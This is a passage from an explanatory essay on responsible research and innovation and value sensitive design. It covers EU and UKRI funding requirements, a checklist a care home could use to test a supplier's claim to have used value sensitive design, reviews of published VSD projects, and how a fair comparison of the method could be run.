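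RRI also lost its status as a cross-cutting issue. Promoting it remains one of the programme's operational objectives, but it is much less visible than before. Part of RRI has, however, entered the evaluation criteria through open science. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten note that evaluators now consider open science, which can include involving citizens, when they judge a proposal's excellence. But open science is mainly about sharing knowledge and gives researchers less reason to question their aims.

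In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor for 2028 to 2034. The European Parliament's *Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2028–2034* (2025) describes it as part of a wider EU budget meant to strengthen sovereignty, competitiveness and resilience. Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of 'Horizon Europe' 2028-2034 proposal* reports that the research budget would double to €175 billion, and that members of the Parliament worried about the programme's governance and about research with both civil and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2025/0543/COD COM (2025) 543* (2025) lists the legislative procedure as ongoing. Economic priorities crowded out RRI in both earlier cases, and the same could easily happen in a larger programme built around competitiveness.

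### What British funders ask for in 2026

EPSRC is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together Britain's seven research councils. In May 2026 UKRI introduced a standard set of policy questions for new funding opportunities, including questions on ethics and RRI. The questions are mandatory for research grants and fellowships.

UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, updated in September 2026, requires applicants to describe the ethical and RRI implications of their work, or explain why they see none. Assessors look for an evaluation of the wider implications, and for plans to increase the benefits, reduce unintended harm and manage these issues throughout the project. Applicants also answer a separate question about how others could misuse the research. These requirements go well beyond the standard paragraph that EPSRC used to put in its calls,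 because every applicant has to write a response and assessors have to read it.

The question is narrower than EPSRC's own framework, however, because it leaves out the motivations for the research, whom the team has consulted, and what could make it change direction. UKRI's *Responsible innovation* (July 2026) still refers researchers to the framework, but it also lists reducing barriers to the adoption of research as one of the aims of responsible innovation. If the public doesn't want a technology, that could then look like a barrier to overcome.

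Universities may pass on this emphasis on risk. The University of Glasgow's *Responsible Research and Innovation Guidance for IAA Applicants*, written for researchers seeking money to put their results to use, defines RRI as a way to achieve positive impact by dealing with negative impacts and risks. However, it also encourages applicants to explore the views of partners and stakeholders. UKRI could restore more of the original idea by also asking applicants whom they have consulted about the project's purpose and what they changed as a result.

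## Checking whether the work was done and whether it helped

Funders such as UKRI judge what applicants plan to do. But when the makers of a finished product say they followed VSD, the people who buy, fund or inspect it have no official list of steps to check that claim against, because the method is so flexible.

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) names five outcomes that a complete project should produce, and these can be used as a checklist. For example, if a care home is considering GPS trackers for residents with dementia and the supplier says it followed value-sensitive design, the manager could ask for the items in the table.

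| Outcome | Evidence to ask for | What a good answer might include |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect stakeholders identified | The list, how the team compiled it, whom it left out and why | Room-mates and visitors, as well as residents and nurses |
| Values identified and defined | A written definition of each value, its source and any later changes | "Autonomy means that residents can go for a walk without asking" |
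| Harms and benefits understood | Harms and benefits for each group, with the interviews or tests behind them | Residents walk more, but nurses look in on them less often |
| Value conflicts handled | A real conflict, the options, the rule for choosing and who decided | A daughter wants constant tracking and her father does not |
| Technical measures given | A feature or limit for each value, with a test result | The map stays blank until a resident leaves an agreed area |

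Documents are easy to write after the work is finished, so the manager should also ask for dates and early versions. A definition of autonomy written in the month before launch can't have shaped the design. A quick test is to pick one feature and ask which value it serves, then pick one value and ask where it appears in the product. The manager can also ask what the team changed after talking to people. If nothing changed, either the first design was already very good or the conversations came too late.

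### How published projects did

Winkler and Spiekermann searched for academic papers on VSD from 1996 to 2016 and could read 219 of them. Of these, 106 carried out none of the three investigations. Another 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed techniques, and 11 proposed extensions to the method. The remaining 17 described projects that had developed a technology using all three investigations.

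| What the project reported | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Technical measures to address the values | 17 |
| Empirical methods in enough detail to repeat | 11 |
| A search for possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| The possibility of value conflicts | 7 |
| Demographic details of the people who took part | 7 |
| Iteration between the investigations | 4 |
| A specific or repeatable way of finding stakeholders | 3 |
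| A structured method for handling value conflicts | 1 |

The perfect score for technical measures is less impressive than it looks because, in 11 projects, the project teams relied mostly on what they already knew, reviewing existing technology and matching familiar features to values, such as encryption to security. The definitions of values were the hardest to check because Winkler and Spiekermann could not clearly tell how any of the 17 teams had arrived at theirs.

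Four projects reported iteration, including the cookie project and CodeCOOP, the engineers' code-sharing system. Seven teams went straight from conceptual work to technical work and consulted people only afterwards. If a team has time for only one round, Winkler and Spiekermann advise doing the empirical work before the technical work, so that what people say can still affect the design.

These counts cover only what researchers wrote down, and a short conference paper may leave out much careful work. They may also be slightly harsh. Winkler and Spiekermann credit only CodeCOOP with using value dams and flows, the only structured method for conflicts in the review, but the study of phones for monitoring teenagers, another of the 17 projects, used it too. Spiekermann was also helping to write IEEE 7000, and so had some reason to notice VSD's looseness. But the review lists all 17 projects,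 so anyone can check its judgements. It doesn't include companies that used VSD without publishing anything.

### What has improved

In a 2023 review of almost three decades of VSD, Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen concluded that researchers often neglect technical investigations. This is a serious weakness in a design method, because a project without technical work may produce a sound analysis of privacy and leave the product unchanged.

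Recent work on AI looks better in this respect. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* covers 37 studies that applied VSD to AI, and 21 of them carried out all three investigations. But many described their technical work only in vague terms such as "technical analyses" and seldom explained how they turned a value into a requirement. Some collected people's opinions of a prototype but left the redesign for later.

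Only one of the 37 studies reported iteration. This probably understates how often iteration happened, since the same review describes several teams that refined prototypes after feedback. The two reviews also chose their studies differently, so the drop from four in 17 to one in 37 is not good evidence of a decline, though it does suggest that reporting has not improved much.

In *Exploring ethical values in software systems*, Alidoosti, Lago and colleagues (2025) reviewed 85 studies from across software engineering. They found that indirect stakeholders are still hard to identify and that their concerns get too little attention. They also found that engineers still need ways to resolve value conflicts and build values into software. To help, the review provides a map of stakeholder types and a model of how ethical values relate to one another.

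The clearest improvement is in the tools. Researchers can now use the stakeholder tokens toolkit to work out whom a technology affects, and participatory value evaluation to study trade-offs. A supplier can therefore no longer excuse a vague answer about stakeholders by saying that no method exists.

### Proof of process and proof of benefit

A supplier could produce all five outcomes and still sell trackers that leave residents worse off. The checklist provides evidence that a team did the work, much as the EU's indicators recorded whether a project planned to involve the public. Showing that the work helped requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and there is much less evidence of that kind.

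The most direct comparison concerns the early stage, when a team is still collecting ideas. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) tested the three ethical questions that IEEE 7000 uses against ordinary product planning. First, 71 master's students in information systems wrote a product roadmap, a plan of the features a company will add over time, based on new technology, competitors and customers' needs. Some weeks later, after six hours of teaching on ethical theory, they analysed the same product again using the utilitarian, virtue ethics and duty ethics questions.

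Twelve students worked on an app for bicycle couriers and 24 on a smart teddy bear. The other 35 worked in 18 small teams on a real telemedicine platform, which the head of the start-up behind it presented to them. Two researchers coded more than 2,000 ideas. In the ethical task, they counted only ideas that the same student or team had not already put in the roadmap.

| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Ethical questions |
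|---|---|---|
| Ideas that involved a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Kinds of value covered, such as technical or social | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The originality score is higher when fewer other participants had the same idea, and an idea that 30% of them mentioned scores 0.7. The roadmaps focused on technical values such as security and ease of use. The ethical questions led students to ask, for example, whether a child who always has a digital companion will be less brave without it.

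The differences are large, but the experiment's design explains some of them. The students all did the roadmap first, so by the second task they had already thought about the product and had more teaching. Removing repeated ideas prevents double counting, but it also takes many of the most common ideas out of the ethical list, which probably raises its originality score. Bednar and Spiekermann advise caution about the statistical comparison because they didn't randomise the order.

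The instructions matter even more. The ethical task asked directly about harms, and the roadmap task did not. The difference of ten harms to none therefore shows that people list harms when asked, which is useful to a company whose planning never includes the question. It doesn't show that the ethical theories made the difference. To test that, the experiment needed another group that spent the same time answering a plain question such as "What could go wrong, and for whom?"

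The same students' answers also show what a long list can miss. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, an earlier paper from the project, the utilitarian question produced 583 of the 1,264 value ideas, the virtue question 386 and the duty question 295. The utilitarian answers often repeated prominent concerns such as health and privacy, while the virtue question produced 44 of the 47 character traits mentioned. Students always answered the duty question last, so its lower total may partly reflect tiredness. Across all three questions, the only environmental value anyone raised was a greener city with bicycles replacing cars, and nobody mentioned the electronic waste from a smart teddy bear.

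Bednar and Spiekermann counted ideas without judging how useful they were. Eighteen ideas are better than five only if some of the extra ones matter and the team can tell which. The students were also doing coursework for credit, whereas a company's planners would know more about their customers and have to justify a budget.

After analysing a product, students in one part of the project had to decide whether to invest in it. Bednar (2023), in *Bridging ethics and technology design*, reports that they largely ignored their own critical arguments and remained optimistic about the technology, which Bednar interprets as a bias in favour of innovation. The students had no money at stake, but the finding is a good reason not to accept a long list of harms as evidence that a team acted on any of them.

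### Evidence from products in use

Follow-ups of released systems are scarce. The published study of CodeCOOP covers how the engineers took up the system (its "appropriation") as well as its design. Dahl and Holbø, whose study is also among the 17, examined a GPS tracker already in use in dementia care. Studies like these can reveal problems that people in a workshop would not predict. But neither could compare the product with a version that a similar team had built without VSD, so we can't learn from them how much the method contributed.

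A product can also change what its users care about, which makes the original list of values an unreliable standard. A resident who agreed to a tracker for safety may come to value the freedom to walk alone, or may start to feel watched. *Evaluating value mediation in patients with chronic low-back pain using virtual reality* (2022) studies how a virtual-reality system affected patients' values. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* calls for more research on how stakeholders' values change after an AI system is released.

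### Why a comparison is hard

Companies rarely pay to build the same product twice, once with VSD and once without. Comparing existing products is cheaper but misleading, because teams that choose VSD probably cared more about their users to begin with and may also have had more time. Extra weeks spent talking to people might improve a design whatever the method.

Choosing a measure is harder still. If a VSD team decides that its product should promote autonomy and then tests for autonomy, the product will look better than a rival designed for convenience. But a measure both teams accept, such as sales or customer satisfaction, may leave out indirect stakeholders, who are one of the main reasons for using VSD. Some benefits are also hard to measure because they are harms avoided, such as a scandal that never happened or a harmful feature that the team dropped.

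### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would give teams with similar experience the same product brief and randomly assign each team either to use VSD or to spend the same number of extra hours on ordinary user research. Before anyone saw a design, an independent panel that included indirect stakeholders would choose and publish the measures. People would then use the products for several months, and the evaluators would not know which method had produced which product. The test would also record each team's costs and any decision not to build a feature.

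Such a test needs many teams. Having 10,000 people try two apps would reveal a lot about the apps but very little about the two methods, because one team may simply have been better. With 20 teams in each group, by the usual statistical standards, researchers could reliably detect a difference only if the average VSD team did better than about four in five of the ordinary teams. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 80 teams in each group. Student teams could make this affordable, though they would provide weaker evidence about companies.

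A buyer can find out whether a particular design helps through a smaller test than evaluating VSD itself would require. A supplier could randomly show people either its value-sensitive design or a standard one, as researchers have already done with different versions of consent banners. This would not show whether VSD caused any improvement.

The care home could run a small version itself by choosing at random which wards get the trackers first, and measuring the same things on every ward before the first trackers are introduced and six months after. Useful measures would include how often residents go outside, how many get lost, how much time nurses spend with them, and whether residents or their representatives can say who sees the resident's location. A few wards would not prove much, but the manager would learn more from them than from the supplier's account of its method. The contract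 could also require the supplier to change the settings, or take the trackers back, if residents go out less than before.
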